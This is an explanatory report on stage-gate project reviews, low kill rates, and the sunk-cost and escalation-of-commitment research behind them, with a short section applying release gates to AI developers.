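# Escalation of commitment and why stage gates rarely kill projects

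## What is a stage gate, and what is it supposed to stop?

A stage gate is a scheduled decision point in a project. Before an organisation pays for the next stage of work, a person or committee reviews what the last stage produced and approves the project, suspends it, sends it back or stops it. Manufacturers use gates when they develop new products, and defence ministries, drug companies and AI developers have similar arrangements.

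A stage gate lets an organisation spend a little on a project, learn something, and only then decide whether to spend more. Early stages cost much less than later ones, so stopping a weak project early loses little money. A gate is supposed to stop any project that is no longer worth the cost of its next stage, even if it looked good when it began.

### The Stage-Gate model

Robert Cooper, now a professor emeritus at McMaster University in Canada, devised the best-known version. *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (Cooper, 1994) traces the first generation of such systems to NASA in the 1960s. Cooper's own model drew on research from the 1970s and 1980s into why some new products succeed. The name "Stage-Gate" first appeared in print in 1988, according to his *The Stage-Gate Model*. It is now a registered trademark, and Cooper co-founded a company that sells the method, so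 he has a financial interest in the benefits he claims for it. It is less doubtful that the method is common. Cooper cites one benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop products used it, and a more recent worldwide survey in which about 54% used Stage-Gate or something similar.

The model starts with a search for ideas, followed by five stages:

1. Concept: a quick look at the market and the technology, mostly from existing sources.
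2. Business case: interviews with customers, feasibility studies, a financial forecast and a definition of the product.
3. Development: detailed design, ending in a working prototype.
4. Testing and validation: field trials, laboratory tests and trial production.
5. Launch: full production, marketing and sales.

A gate precedes each of the five stages and has three parts: deliverables, criteria and an output. The project team brings the deliverables, such as test results, a financial analysis and a plan for the next stage. The committee judges them against criteria it fixed in advance. Some criteria concern readiness, or whether the team has finished the work, and others concern value, or whether the product is worth having. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) gives a typical scorecard for value: strategic fit, advantage over competing products, attractiveness of the market, use of the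 firm's existing strengths, technical feasibility, and reward against risk. The output is a decision and, if the decision is to proceed, the money and people for the next stage.

Gatekeepers make the decision at each gate. In Cooper's model they are senior managers from several departments who control the resources the project needs. For large projects, the firm's leadership team takes over from the third gate onwards. The gatekeeper's role is different from that of the sponsor, who started or championed the project and answers for its success, although in a small firm one person may well be both.

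Cooper insists that a gate is not a progress check. A project can be on time and within budget and still have become a bad investment, because customers disliked the prototype or a competitor got there first. He also objects to what he calls a "hollow Go", an approval with no staff or money attached. Gatekeepers grant too many of these because they don't have to commit any resources. He adds that gatekeepers in many firms rarely use their power to kill projects.

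Gates also differ in strictness. The PDMA Handbook's *Gates Types and Their Components* distinguishes rigid gates, where a single missed criterion can halt the project, from flexible ones, where some tasks with long lead times may move ahead before the project has met every criterion. Cooper recommends this kind of overlap for launches. A firm may train its sales force and order raw materials during testing, even though the gatekeepers may still cancel the product. This saves time, but it means the firm has spent part of the launch money before anyone has approved the launch.

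### What gatekeepers can decide

Cooper lists four outcomes. *Go* releases the resources for the next stage. *Kill* ends the project. *Hold* suspends it. *Recycle* sends it back to redo or complete the work of the stage it was about to leave.

In practice, committees also use two other decisions. A *conditional pass* lets the project proceed on the promise that missing work or evidence will follow, and a *waiver* lets it proceed even though it has failed to meet a stated criterion.

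An invented product shows how these differ. A company wants to sell a battery-powered sensor that warns householders of leaking pipes.

At the gate before development, the team presents its business case. The criteria require interviews with thirty householders, but the team has done only eight, so the gatekeepers recycle the project, meaning they send it back for more work. Two months later the team returns with all thirty. The gatekeepers decide "go" and approve $2 million, six engineers and a date for the next review.

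At the gate before testing, the prototype works, but one deliverable is missing because the laboratory had no free slot to test battery life in the cold. The gatekeepers grant a conditional pass. Field trials can begin, and the team promises the battery result within ten weeks.

At the gate before launch, the gatekeepers learn that the battery lasts three years, not the five the criterion requires. An insurance company that had planned to buy most of the first batch hasn't decided whether to accept three years, so the gatekeepers put the project on hold. If the insurer accepts the shorter life, the gatekeepers approve the launch with the criterion still unmet, which is a waiver. If the insurer refuses, most of the expected sales disappear and the gatekeepers kill the product.

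Writers on the subject often confuse the conditional pass with the waiver. Nobody knew at the second of these gates whether the battery was good enough, but everybody knew at the third that it fell short of the standard. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2017), in *Assessment of Back-Up Plan, Delay, and Waiver Options at Project Gate Reviews*, use "waiver" for approval with work still missing, which this report calls a conditional pass. They argue that the textbook choice between go and kill omits much of what happens when work is incomplete. Killing a valuable project over a late test would often be an overreaction, and a plain go may be reckless. Committees therefore also delay, switch to a back-up plan, or approve the project and hope that the team catches up.

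Their method for choosing among these options is simple arithmetic, and one of their cases, from the oil company BP, shows both how it works and how a committee can depart from it. BP was extending an offshore platform in the Gulf of Mexico to reach 58 million barrels of stranded oil. A new undersea control module had not passed its pressure test by the time of the gate. The team could carry on with it, at a further $2.1 million, or switch to a proven module for $5.8 million. If the new module failed later, BP would face $10 million of rework and a delay worth $25 million. With p as the probability that the new module works, the expected cost of carrying on, in millions of dollars, was

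2.1 + (1 − p) × 35

and this falls below 5.8 only if p is above roughly 0.9. The project managers put p at 50%, which gives an expected cost of $19.6 million. The technology specialists said 80%, which gives $9.1 million. On either estimate the proven module was the better choice. The team applied for permission to carry on with the new one anyway, and got it.

Olechowski and colleagues attribute this partly to the team focusing on its budget for the current phase, in which the new module looked cheap, and partly to the team neglecting the cost of failure. They also report that the new module apparently offered more redundancy, which their model left out, so the decision may have been better than the calculation suggests. But nobody had put a value on that redundancy in the application, so the gatekeepers could hardly have weighed it there. In another case from the same project, a conditional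 pass for a pipe-inspection tool was the cheapest option by everyone's estimates, and the tool passed its test within two quarters.

Olechowski and colleagues also describe a safer variant, in which the committee sets a date to check on the missing work while there is still time to change course. None of the teams they observed had considered it.

Cooper himself now wants conditional approval to be the normal result. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) argue that early Stage-Gate systems leaned towards preventing false positives (bad projects that get through). They say firms should now worry more about false negatives (good projects stopped too soon), because markets move faster and testing has become cheaper. They want gatekeepers to ask whether there is "a good reason not to move ahead" and, if there isn't, to let the project proceed while experiments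 continue.

This is a large change because it shifts the burden of proof from the sponsor to whoever has doubts. Cooper and Zhao recognize the risk that projects will then continue without serious review. They propose a live display of each project's prospects, so that gatekeepers can call a meeting as soon as the figures worsen. They found no existing tool that does this for product development.

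### Sunk costs and the textbook rule

By the time a project reaches a late gate, the organisation has spent a lot on it. Economists call this a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that no present decision can recover. The textbook rule is to ignore it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending proposals, tells officials to exclude sunk costs and count only the costs and benefits of decisions they still have to make.

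In the leak sensor example, the company has spent $3 million by the launch gate, and launching will cost $1 million more. If the insurer refuses the product, the company expects to earn only $600,000 from it. Launching would then add $400,000 to the loss, so the company should stop, however painful it is to write off the $3 million.

Now suppose that the insurer accepts, and expected earnings are $2.5 million. The company will have spent $4 million to earn that, so the project as a whole still loses money. But the company should launch anyway, because it would lose $1.5 million in total, compared with $3 million if it stopped. The rule therefore doesn't always favor killing a project. It forbids arguing "this has cost far too much already, so we must stop" as well as "we have spent too much to stop".

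What the organisation has bought may have other uses, and HM Treasury tells officials to count the value of the best alternative use. If another firm would pay $2 million for the sensor's design and tooling, the company should sell them, because launching would bring in only $1.5 million after the remaining costs.

People find the rule hard to follow. They are more likely to continue something once they have invested in it, a tendency that Arkes and Blumer (1985) named the "sunk cost effect" in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. Their experiments found it both in questionnaire answers and in how people used theatre tickets. They illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket and would rather stay at home. The other paid twelve dollars and insists on going, although the money is gone either way. They found the same reasoning in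 the US Senate in 1981, where two senators defended a canal project, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, by arguing that stopping would waste what the government had already spent.

### When continuing is a mistake, and when it is not

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The sunk cost effect is one possible cause. A manager may also escalate because she started the project, or because nobody in the organisation wants to bring bad news.

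Carrying on after bad news is not always an error. The team may be able to fix the problem, or the remaining cost may be small beside the remaining benefit, as with the sensor that the insurer accepted. The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) go further in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, arguing that it is often rational to consider sunk costs themselves because of what past spending reveals, because of reputation, and because money and time are limited. For example, a firm that has used up most of its budget on one design may be unable to afford a fresh start on another.

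Baliga and Ely base a similar defence on memory in *Mnemonomics*. An investor may forget some of her reasons for starting a project, but the amount she chose to spend is still a clue to how promising it looked. In their theory, having already spent a lot can make her either more eager or less eager to finish.

These arguments change the textbook rule less than they seem to. In each, past spending matters only because it provides information about the future or limits what the decision-maker can do next. The argument from memory is also weaker for a well-run gate than for a person acting alone, because the written business case records why the project began.

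Here, a false pass means approving a project that the gatekeepers should have stopped on the evidence they had at the time. A bad outcome therefore does not prove a bad decision. The approval may well have been a false pass if the product fails because of a defect described in the gate papers, but not if it fails because of a recession nobody foresaw.

### The same decisions at an AI developer

A company that builds large AI models makes a similar series of decisions. It first decides to train a new model and sets aside data, staff and computing power. Once the model is trained, the company can run it on its own machines, and employees may start using it, for instance to write software or help with research. Safety testers check whether it could help someone commit a serious crime, such as breaking into computer systems, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, at the release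 gate, the company decides whether to offer the model to outside users.

The steps can overlap. Testers can start before training ends, employees may be using the model before testing ends, and a company may release it to a few customers before everyone else.

If the company kills the leak sensor before launch, work on it ends and nobody uses it, but a trained AI model still exists after its developer decides against releasing it. Employees can keep using the model, and the developer can train it further or use it to help build its successor. Stopping the release keeps the model from outside customers, but by itself does nothing about dangers that arise inside the AI company, such as theft of the model or harmful actions it takes while employees are using it.

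The sunk-cost rule applies here too. The developer has already paid for training by the time it reaches the release gate, so the gatekeepers should disregard that money and compare the future benefits of release with its future costs. It also matters whose costs they count. HM Treasury's appraisals include costs to anyone in society, but a company's profit forecast can leave out harm to strangers unless the gate's criteria include it.

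### The question of a high approval rate

Suppose a committee makes twenty gate decisions in a year and kills one project. Its kill rate, kills divided by decisions, is 5%. The rate could be that low because the meetings are a formality and the gatekeepers approve almost anything. It could also be that low because teams know the committee is strict and drop their weak projects before the meeting, so nearly everything it sees deserves approval.

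When gatekeepers approve almost every project, the gate may be failing to stop weak projects, or the projects may be good. The waiver rate, which is the number of waivers divided by the number of decisions in which the project missed at least one criterion, would help distinguish the two. Approving nineteen sound projects is different from approving nineteen projects of which twelve had failed a test. It would also help to know how the projects turned out after approval, and whether the papers the gatekeepers reviewed already contained evidence of trouble. Few organisations publish any of this.

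## How often do gates kill projects, and what does a low kill rate show?

Researchers have rarely counted how many projects are killed at product-development gates. They have mostly asked managers how their gates work, how many ideas the firm needs for one success, and how many of its products do well. The answers suggest that many gates seldom stop a project, but they don't provide a reliable kill rate. Even a reliable rate would not show on its own whether a gate works.

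### What managers say about their gates

Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (2004), in *Benchmarking Best NPD Practices-III*, surveyed 105 business units about new product development (NPD). Of these, 74% claimed to have gates and 72% had named gatekeepers, but only 47% had well-defined criteria for a go or kill decision. Fewer than 30% measured how well their products performed, so most had little way to check whether their gatekeepers chose well. On closer inspection, some firms' gates were mostly progress reviews that rarely ended projects.

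In 2006, writing about his benchmarking with the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), Cooper listed seven good practices, including tough gates where mediocre projects "really do get killed". On average, about a third of firms used each practice. This is the closest Cooper comes to a figure for how many firms have gates that really stop projects, and the share for gates alone could be higher or lower.

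*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) reports a later survey of 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. Of these, 70.8% had named gatekeepers, much as in the earlier survey. But in about half of the businesses, people used gate meetings to exchange information or hear updates rather than to make decisions. Absent gatekeepers and cancelled meetings were also common in about half. Only 37.3% of respondents said that gatekeepers usually made high-quality contributions.

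Gate meetings that end without a decision also distort the kill rate, because the rate includes only decisions. Suppose a firm holds forty gate meetings, reaches a decision at twenty of them and kills two projects. Its kill rate is 10%, but only 5% of its meetings ended a project, and the projects at the twenty meetings without a decision continued without approval.

All of this is self-reported, and the sample was not random. Cooper and Edgett sent the questionnaire to APQC members interested in product innovation and to the mailing list of the Product Development Institute, where Cooper was president and Edgett chief executive. Firms on those lists probably take gates more seriously than most, so gates elsewhere may be even weaker. On the other hand, both men sell help with gates, so their business benefits from a finding that half of all gates don't work.

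Their comparison of successful and unsuccessful firms is less reliable than the finding about missing decisions. They report that 85% of the best performers had specific go/kill criteria, against a quarter of the worst. But the best performers were 12.9% of the sample, or at most about 27 businesses. Each business also rated its own success, and managers who think their business is doing well may judge its meetings more favorably.

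Other consultants describe a similar pattern with less evidence. McKinsey says that companies rarely delay or halt funding at a traditional stage gate, so attendees have little reason to prepare for a decision. According to *Predicting New Product Success with AI*, an undated article from Stage-Gate, the company Cooper co-founded, 85% of businesses lack a clear process for ending weak projects.

### How many projects survive

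The Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body, has surveyed firms five times since 1990. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues, in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, set the results side by side:

| Survey | Responses | Ideas per success | Products successful by the firm's own definition | Products successful in profit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
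| 1990 | 189 | 11.0 | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| 1995 | 383 | 6.6 | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| 2004 | 416 | 7.0 | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| 2012 | 453 | no figure | 61.0% | 56.1% |
| 2021 | 651 | no figure | 59.6% | 55.6% |

The success rate has hardly changed in thirty years, but the samples differ a good deal. North American firms supplied only 6% of the responses in 2021, and Knudsen and colleagues advise caution in comparing that survey with earlier ones.

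If 59% of launched products succeeded in 2004, a firm launched about 1.7 products for each success. It needed seven ideas for each success, so it dropped about three quarters of its ideas before launch. The survey results don't show at what stage. A firm may have rejected most of them in a ten-minute discussion, long before spending much on them.

For the later, more expensive part of the process, Cooper cites a PDMA estimate that only one in four projects entering development becomes a commercial success. Firms cancel the rest or see them fail in the market. This estimate is hard to reconcile with his complaint that gatekeepers rarely kill anything. If about 60% of launched products succeed, a 25% success rate implies that only about 42% of projects entering development reach the market. Cooper's model has two more gates between the start of development and launch. If the remaining 58% of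 projects all ended at those gates, each gate would kill about 35% of the projects it reviewed.

That calculation combines figures from different samples and years, so it is not very reliable. Firms may also cancel many projects outside gates, such as when they cut a budget or lose a customer. Still, the calculation gives some reason to doubt that low kill rates are universal. Drug trials are another exception, because they stop most candidates.

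The estimates of success after approval don't agree either. Cooper and Zhao, citing the 2021 PDMA survey, say that 30% of projects approved for development succeed. But Knudsen and colleagues report a success rate of 59.6% from that survey, and their figure is a share of new products, not of projects approved for development. Stage-Gate claims that about 80% of decisions to invest are wrong, which would mean a success rate of about 20%.

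A committee may also be right to approve a prototype even if it later rightly kills the product because customers dislike it. Cooper describes the one-in-four estimate as "one right decision out of four", which is too harsh because it counts every later cancellation as a mistake.

Cooper's 2026 publications don't fill the gap. In *Stage-Gate®*, Cooper (2026) credits gates with "fewer weak projects" but gives no kill rate. For recent survey data, both this article and the one with Zhao rely on figures from 2021.

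The 2021 survey measured firms' willingness to make kill decisions only by their own ratings on a seven-point scale. The best firms rated themselves higher than the rest did, and 75.3% of their products succeeded, compared with 51.4% at the other firms. Killing weak projects may well have helped, but Knudsen and colleagues used the success rate itself to decide which firms were best, and they warn that their methods can't establish causes. A firm with plenty of good ideas waiting can also kill projects more readily.

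### Gates without teeth

Cooper attributes low kill rates to many gates lacking "teeth". Schmidt's *Gate Decisions* quotes Cooper's 1993 comparison of projects to an express train that slows down at stations but is never meant to stop before market launch. In many of the firms Cooper investigated, nobody had ever intended to kill a project once it was under way.

One cause of a low kill rate is the hollow Go, an approval without staff or money. Cooper proposes forbidding a Go decision unless the people are available. The committee then runs out of engineers to assign and has to compare each project with the others that need them. Refusing a fairly good project is easier when a better one needs the same staff.

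Without that limit, firms take on too many projects. *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2002) found that leading companies were introducing tougher gates and scorecards because they had too many projects for their resources. In a later example, a company that Cooper calls Acme had 16 major projects, some with less than half a person each. The project leaders had reasonably asked for the equivalent of 60.7 full-time staff, but Acme had only 26.

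Executives sponsored two of Acme's projects, and those two took 66% of the staff. Cooper names executive pressure and company politics among the reasons why projects continue after their prospects fade. Gatekeepers can do little to stop a project if an executive can staff it regardless of their decision. Cooper and Edgett cite a blog post by the market-research firm A.C. Nielsen, which reported that consumer-goods companies with rigorous gates, scorecards and a governing body had six times the annual sales from new products of companies with looser gates and heavy executive involvement. The two groups may also have differed in many other ways.

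Cooper's team ranked Acme's projects by scorecard score and by expected value per unit of staff time still needed. Acme had enough people for only the top six, so it put the other ten on hold. Five of the six then had three times as many staff as before.

Acme didn't kill any of the ten projects it stopped work on. In another of Cooper's examples, a firm cut its list from eight projects to four by holding three and killing one. The two companies stopped work on fourteen projects and killed only one, so a kill rate would miss nearly all of these. A hold releases staff as a kill does and spares the sponsor a final defeat, but the project can come back when the next budget is set.

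Weak criteria are another cause of low kill rates. A committee that asks only whether the team has finished its tasks can send a project back for more work, but it has no grounds for killing one whose tasks are complete, even if nobody will buy the product. Cooper contrasts his gates with NASA's phase reviews of the 1960s, which checked whether a project was ready for the next phase but not whether it was still worth having.

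He recommends scorecards partly because some scoring models have predicted new-product outcomes before development with up to 83% accuracy. How impressive that figure is depends on how many products fail. If three in four fail, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 75% of the time.

### Two gates with the same kill rate

Even an accurate kill rate can mislead. Let b be the share of projects that are bad, meaning that the gatekeepers should stop them on the evidence available. Let s be the chance that the gatekeepers kill a bad project, and f the chance that they kill a good one. Then

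kill rate = bs + (1 − b)f

Here bs is the share of all projects that are bad ones gatekeepers kill, (1 − b)f is the share that are good ones they kill by mistake, and b(1 − s) is the share that are false passes.

Now take two invented committees. The strict one sees mostly good projects and catches nearly all the bad ones. The lenient one sees many bad projects and approves most of them. Their kill rates are

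strict: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.057

lenient: 0.30 × 0.17 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.058

| | Strict committee | Lenient committee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad projects (b) | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of killing a bad project (s) | 95% | 17% |
| Chance of killing a good project (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Kill rate | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| False passes per 100 projects | 0.25 | 24.9 |
| Share of approved projects that are bad | 0.3% | 26% |
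| Share of kills that were correct | 83% | 88% |

The kill rates are almost identical, but the lenient committee lets through about a hundred times as many bad projects. It does little better than chance. Of every hundred projects reviewed, it lets through 25 bad ones, and killing 5.8% at random would let through about 28.

To find the problem, an auditor has to look at the approved projects, not just the killed ones. The lenient committee was right about 88% of its kills, slightly more than the strict one, because it had so many bad projects to choose from. A high kill rate wouldn't prove that a committee was good, since it could reach that rate by killing good projects.

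An independent estimate of b, the share of projects that are bad, would let us calculate the minimum share of decisions that are false passes. A committee can't kill more bad projects than it kills in total, so that minimum is b minus the kill rate. If 30% of projects are bad and the committee kills 5.8%, at least 24.2% of its decisions are false passes, however well it chose which projects to kill.

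The kill rate also depends on whether someone counts decisions or projects. At a kill rate of 5.7% per gate, about one project in four would be killed over five gates. The rate is also unreliable when there are few decisions. If the strict committee made twenty decisions a year, it would kill nothing in about three years out of ten. The problem would be worse for an AI developer with only a few release decisions a year.

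### Telling a strict gate from a rubber stamp

A low kill rate may mean that the firm has already dropped its weak ideas, since cheap screening at the start reduces the share of bad projects at every later gate. But many firms apparently don't screen well. *Finding Good Ideas*, NC State's announcement of a study of how businesses evaluate new products, quotes the study's co-author Mitzi Montoya as saying that firms need "more critical screens upfront".

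A firm can test this explanation by calculating the kill rate separately for each gate. If early screening removes the weak projects, the first gates should kill many projects, the later gates should kill few, and there should be few bad surprises after launch. If the rate is low at every gate, there must be some other explanation.

A project that misses its targets after launch is not necessarily one the gate should have killed. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, only about half of projects on average met their targets for profit, sales or market share. But one manager told them that teams set ambitious sales targets to "showcase their projects" and win funding, and a product can miss an inflated target and still be worth launching. It is fairer to compare what the product earned after the gate with what the firm still had to spend on it at that point.

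Teams may also withdraw weak projects before the committee meets, either because they expect a refusal or because the firm tells them not to wait. Cooper recommends a system of "red flags", in which a project leader must report serious trouble, such as a fall in expected sales or a technical obstacle, as soon as it appears. Senior managers can then hold an emergency review. A firm that does this well will end projects between scheduled gates, so the kill rate at the gates may fall even as the firm stops more projects.

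To check whether teams withdraw projects because they fear the committee, the firm needs a list of every project it started, with the date and reason each one ended. If they do, many withdrawals should come shortly before a review, and the reasons should match criteria the project was about to miss. The firm should record cancelled meetings separately. Otherwise it can't tell whether a project with no gate decision was withdrawn or is still spending money without a review.

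Another innocent explanation for a low kill rate is that a team may fix a fault found at one gate before the next, so the committee has no reason to kill the project. If the leak sensor's battery failed its test in March and passed in June, the papers from the two gates should show whether the engineers improved the battery or the committee lowered the standard.

Original test results are better evidence here than the team's summary. Cooper and Zhao describe teams that treat approval as the goal and put more effort into slides and rehearsals than into learning from customers. Such a team may fix the presentation without changing the product.

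The waiver rate is useful only where the criteria are clear. If a firm has never written down what a project must achieve, its gatekeepers have nothing to waive, so the firm will appear to have no waivers. In the 2004 survey, about half of the business units lacked well-defined criteria.

The most direct check would be to repeat some of the decisions by giving old gate papers to experienced reviewers who don't know what happened to the projects, and asking which ones they would have stopped. The firm could then roughly estimate b and s without treating every commercial failure as a bad decision. The reviewers could make mistakes too, and they would see only what the team had put in the papers. The sample should include killed projects as well as approved ones, because the firm has no sales figures from which to learn that killing a project was a mistake.

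## Why do people keep funding a failing project?

Gatekeepers sometimes approve a failing project even when they have evidence that it is failing. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to make decisions in made-up business scenarios. Two sets of experiments shaped the subject. Barry Staw varied who had made the first decision, while Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer varied how much money had already been spent.

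### Staw's investment exercise

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling income. The company had $10 million to develop either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose between them, and others learned that someone else had already chosen. Each student then saw five years of results, in which either the funded products had begun to make a profit while the others still lost money, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two.

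Students who had chosen the failing products themselves put far more money into them than students who had inherited the choice. When the first investment had gone well, it made little difference who had chosen it. By the time Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) wrote *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, researchers regarded this pattern as established and usually explained it as a need to justify the first decision.

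The company had spent the same $10 million in every version, so the amount of the sunk cost can't explain the difference between the groups.

### The unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer told students to imagine that they ran an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. Another group was told to imagine that they had spent nothing and that an employee had proposed using their last $1 million to develop such a plane, against the same competitor. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

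Perhaps the second group thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the question with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. This addressed the plane's quality, but students with an unfinished plane could now get a $10 million plane for one more million, whereas those starting afresh had to pay the full ten. No version kept both the future cost and the finished product the same for both groups. Being nearly finished may also matter, apart from the money.

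Arkes and Blumer's simpler tests avoid some of these problems. In one, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan anyway. But in another version, students imagined they had won a free trip to either destination, and 44 of 86 picked the $100 trip even though they had paid nothing. Some students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question told them about their own preferences.

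In a theatre experiment with real purchases, Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of a $15 season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The result is suggestive but weak, because the final sample was 54 people, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one.

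### Justifying the first decision

Staw attributes continued funding to self-justification. When a project goes badly, the results threaten the belief of the manager who started it that she is good at her job. Stopping would mean admitting the mistake, but if she spends more and the project recovers, her original decision will look right. Bad news can therefore make further spending more attractive to her, though not to a successor who has no earlier decision to defend.

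Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment gives a rough idea of how much personal responsibility matters. When the company was described in the third person, so that students were judging someone else's project, 37 of 58 (64%) still wanted to finish the plane, and only 2 of 37 (5%) wanted to start one. The gap was 58 percentage points, compared with 69 when students imagined running the company themselves, so most of the effect remained without personal responsibility.

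Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, dispute whether responsibility matters at all. People who choose a project usually prefer it to the alternative, while only some of those assigned a project do. The choosers may put in more money because they still think it is the better project. The preferences that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured accounted for the whole responsibility effect.

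*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) tested both explanations with real money. Participants played a simplified poker game against a computer and could either bet again to reveal another card or quit and keep their remaining points. In some rounds, the computer had made the earlier bets for them. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. They were more likely to keep betting when they had made the earlier bets themselves than when the computer had, even after accounting for their chance of losing.

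Two further experiments measured whether participants had liked the initial bet. Liking the bet and being responsible for it each made them more likely to continue. A sponsor may therefore persist partly because she still believes in the project and partly because it was her decision.

In the same experiments, people who weren't responsible for the earlier bets were more likely to make the opposite mistake and quit when they should have continued. If a company hands the decision to a gatekeeper with no stake in the project, that person may be too quick to kill a good one.

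### Taking risks to recover a loss

A different explanation comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost $9 million will feel the next million much less than the first.

An invented example shows how this can turn a bad bet into an attractive one. Suppose that an executive feels a gain of x million dollars as √x and a loss of x million as −2√x. She can spend $1 million for an 8% chance of receiving $10 million. On average she gets back $0.8 million, so she should refuse. If she has lost nothing so far, the bet feels like

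0.08 × √9 − 0.92 × 2√1 = −1.60

and doing nothing feels like 0, so she does refuse. Now suppose she has already lost $9 million on the project and still measures from the day it began. If the bet succeeds she breaks even, and if it fails she has lost $10 million in total. Her two options feel like

stop: −2√9 = −6.00

continue: 0.08 × 0 − 0.92 × 2√10 = −5.82

She continues, although the bet is as bad as before.

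This depends on where she starts counting. If she accepted the $9 million as gone and counted from today, she would be back in the first situation and would refuse, but people often don't do this. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) describes the economist Richard Thaler's idea that people keep a mental account open for each purchase until they receive its benefit, and find it painful to close the account at a loss. Stopping a project also makes the loss certain, and according to prospect theory people find certain losses particularly unpleasant.

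People can want to recover a project's losses without being responsible for them. An executive who inherits the project may feel this way, which would explain why so many students wanted to finish someone else's plane project.

The third poker experiment provides some direct support for the theory. People were more likely to continue when the researchers described the outcomes as losses rather than gains. But in a 1994 study using imaginary investments, Schoorman and colleagues found that such wording mattered only when people had little other information. Gatekeepers with a full set of papers may therefore be less easily swayed.

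### Not wanting to waste money

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the pattern without explaining why people find a sure loss so hard to accept. Their explanation was that stopping means admitting the money was wasted.

They tested this by asking 89 students to imagine having two identical ready meals, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. A friend has cancelled dinner, so the student must eat one and throw the other away. The choice makes no financial difference, and 66 students had no preference. Of the others, 21 chose to eat the $5 meal and only two the $3 one. Throwing away the more expensive meal apparently felt more wasteful to those 21.

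Fear of waste can also prevent a good investment. In another question, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers an excellent press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had bought a fleet of trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) chose to buy the press. When it had bought another new press, only 43 of 81 (53%) did, although the offer would improve the company's printing by the same proportion. Some who refused wrote that they already had a good, expensive press. A firm might likewise reject a better design because accepting it would make last year's work look pointless.

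### Protecting a reputation

A sponsor may know that her project is failing and still expect to be better off if it continues. Colleagues may see her as unreliable if she stops it. Experimenters have found that observers trust people who persist with a failing course of action more than people who abandon it.

If her colleagues react in the same way, persisting costs the company money but helps her career. A course on sunk costs won't change her decision, because she already understands them. To change it, the company would have to stop penalising people who end their own projects.

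### How large is the effect on average?

In a meta-analysis, Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about whether to put more money into an unfinished project, which is the kind made at a stage gate.

For decisions to continue projects, Roth and colleagues found an average standardised effect of 0.44 across 62 samples. If this means 0.44 standard deviations and people's willingness to continue follows a bell curve, a sunk cost would raise the share who continue from 50% to about 67%. The plane experiment is the best-known demonstration of the effect, but it is a poor guide to the usual size because the difference between its two groups is about 2 on the same scale, more than four times the average.

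The sunk-cost effect seems to fade with time when people decide whether to use something they have bought, but Roth and colleagues found a larger effect after long delays when people decide whether to continue a project. This is a problem for stage gates, which may be months apart.

Younger people and students showed a stronger sunk-cost effect, and few samples consisted of experienced people who weren't students. Roth and colleagues found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economics. Arkes and Blumer had found much the same when they repeated their ski-trip question. About a third of students chose the more expensive trip whether or not they had studied economics, including those who had just learned about sunk costs in class. Some individual studies suggest that relevant knowledge helps. In one that Roth and colleagues describe, people who knew the kind of decision well showed no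 effect, and in another, accountants and business students did better than psychology students.

According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, an earlier meta-analysis of other causes of escalation found that liking the initial choice had a small positive effect, too small to explain the whole effect of responsibility. It also found no difference between studies in which people made the first decision themselves and studies in which the experimenters assigned it to them. If self-justification were the main cause, one would expect people who made the decision themselves to escalate more.

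### Failed and partial replications

Most of these experiments involve imaginary money. Friedman and colleagues (2007) instead built a computer game in which players sailed between islands and dug for treasure. Travelling to an island used up part of a limited budget. Players then decided whether to keep digging or leave, and anyone prone to the sunk-cost effect should have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach. Roth and colleagues report that most players decided rationally and ignored the cost of the journey. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that the same people showed the usual effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in an actual task.

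Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have also produced mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave a Polish translation of it to 425 people. They excluded 60 who had finished suspiciously fast or taken very long, which left 365, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to products that had done well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, even when the products had failed.

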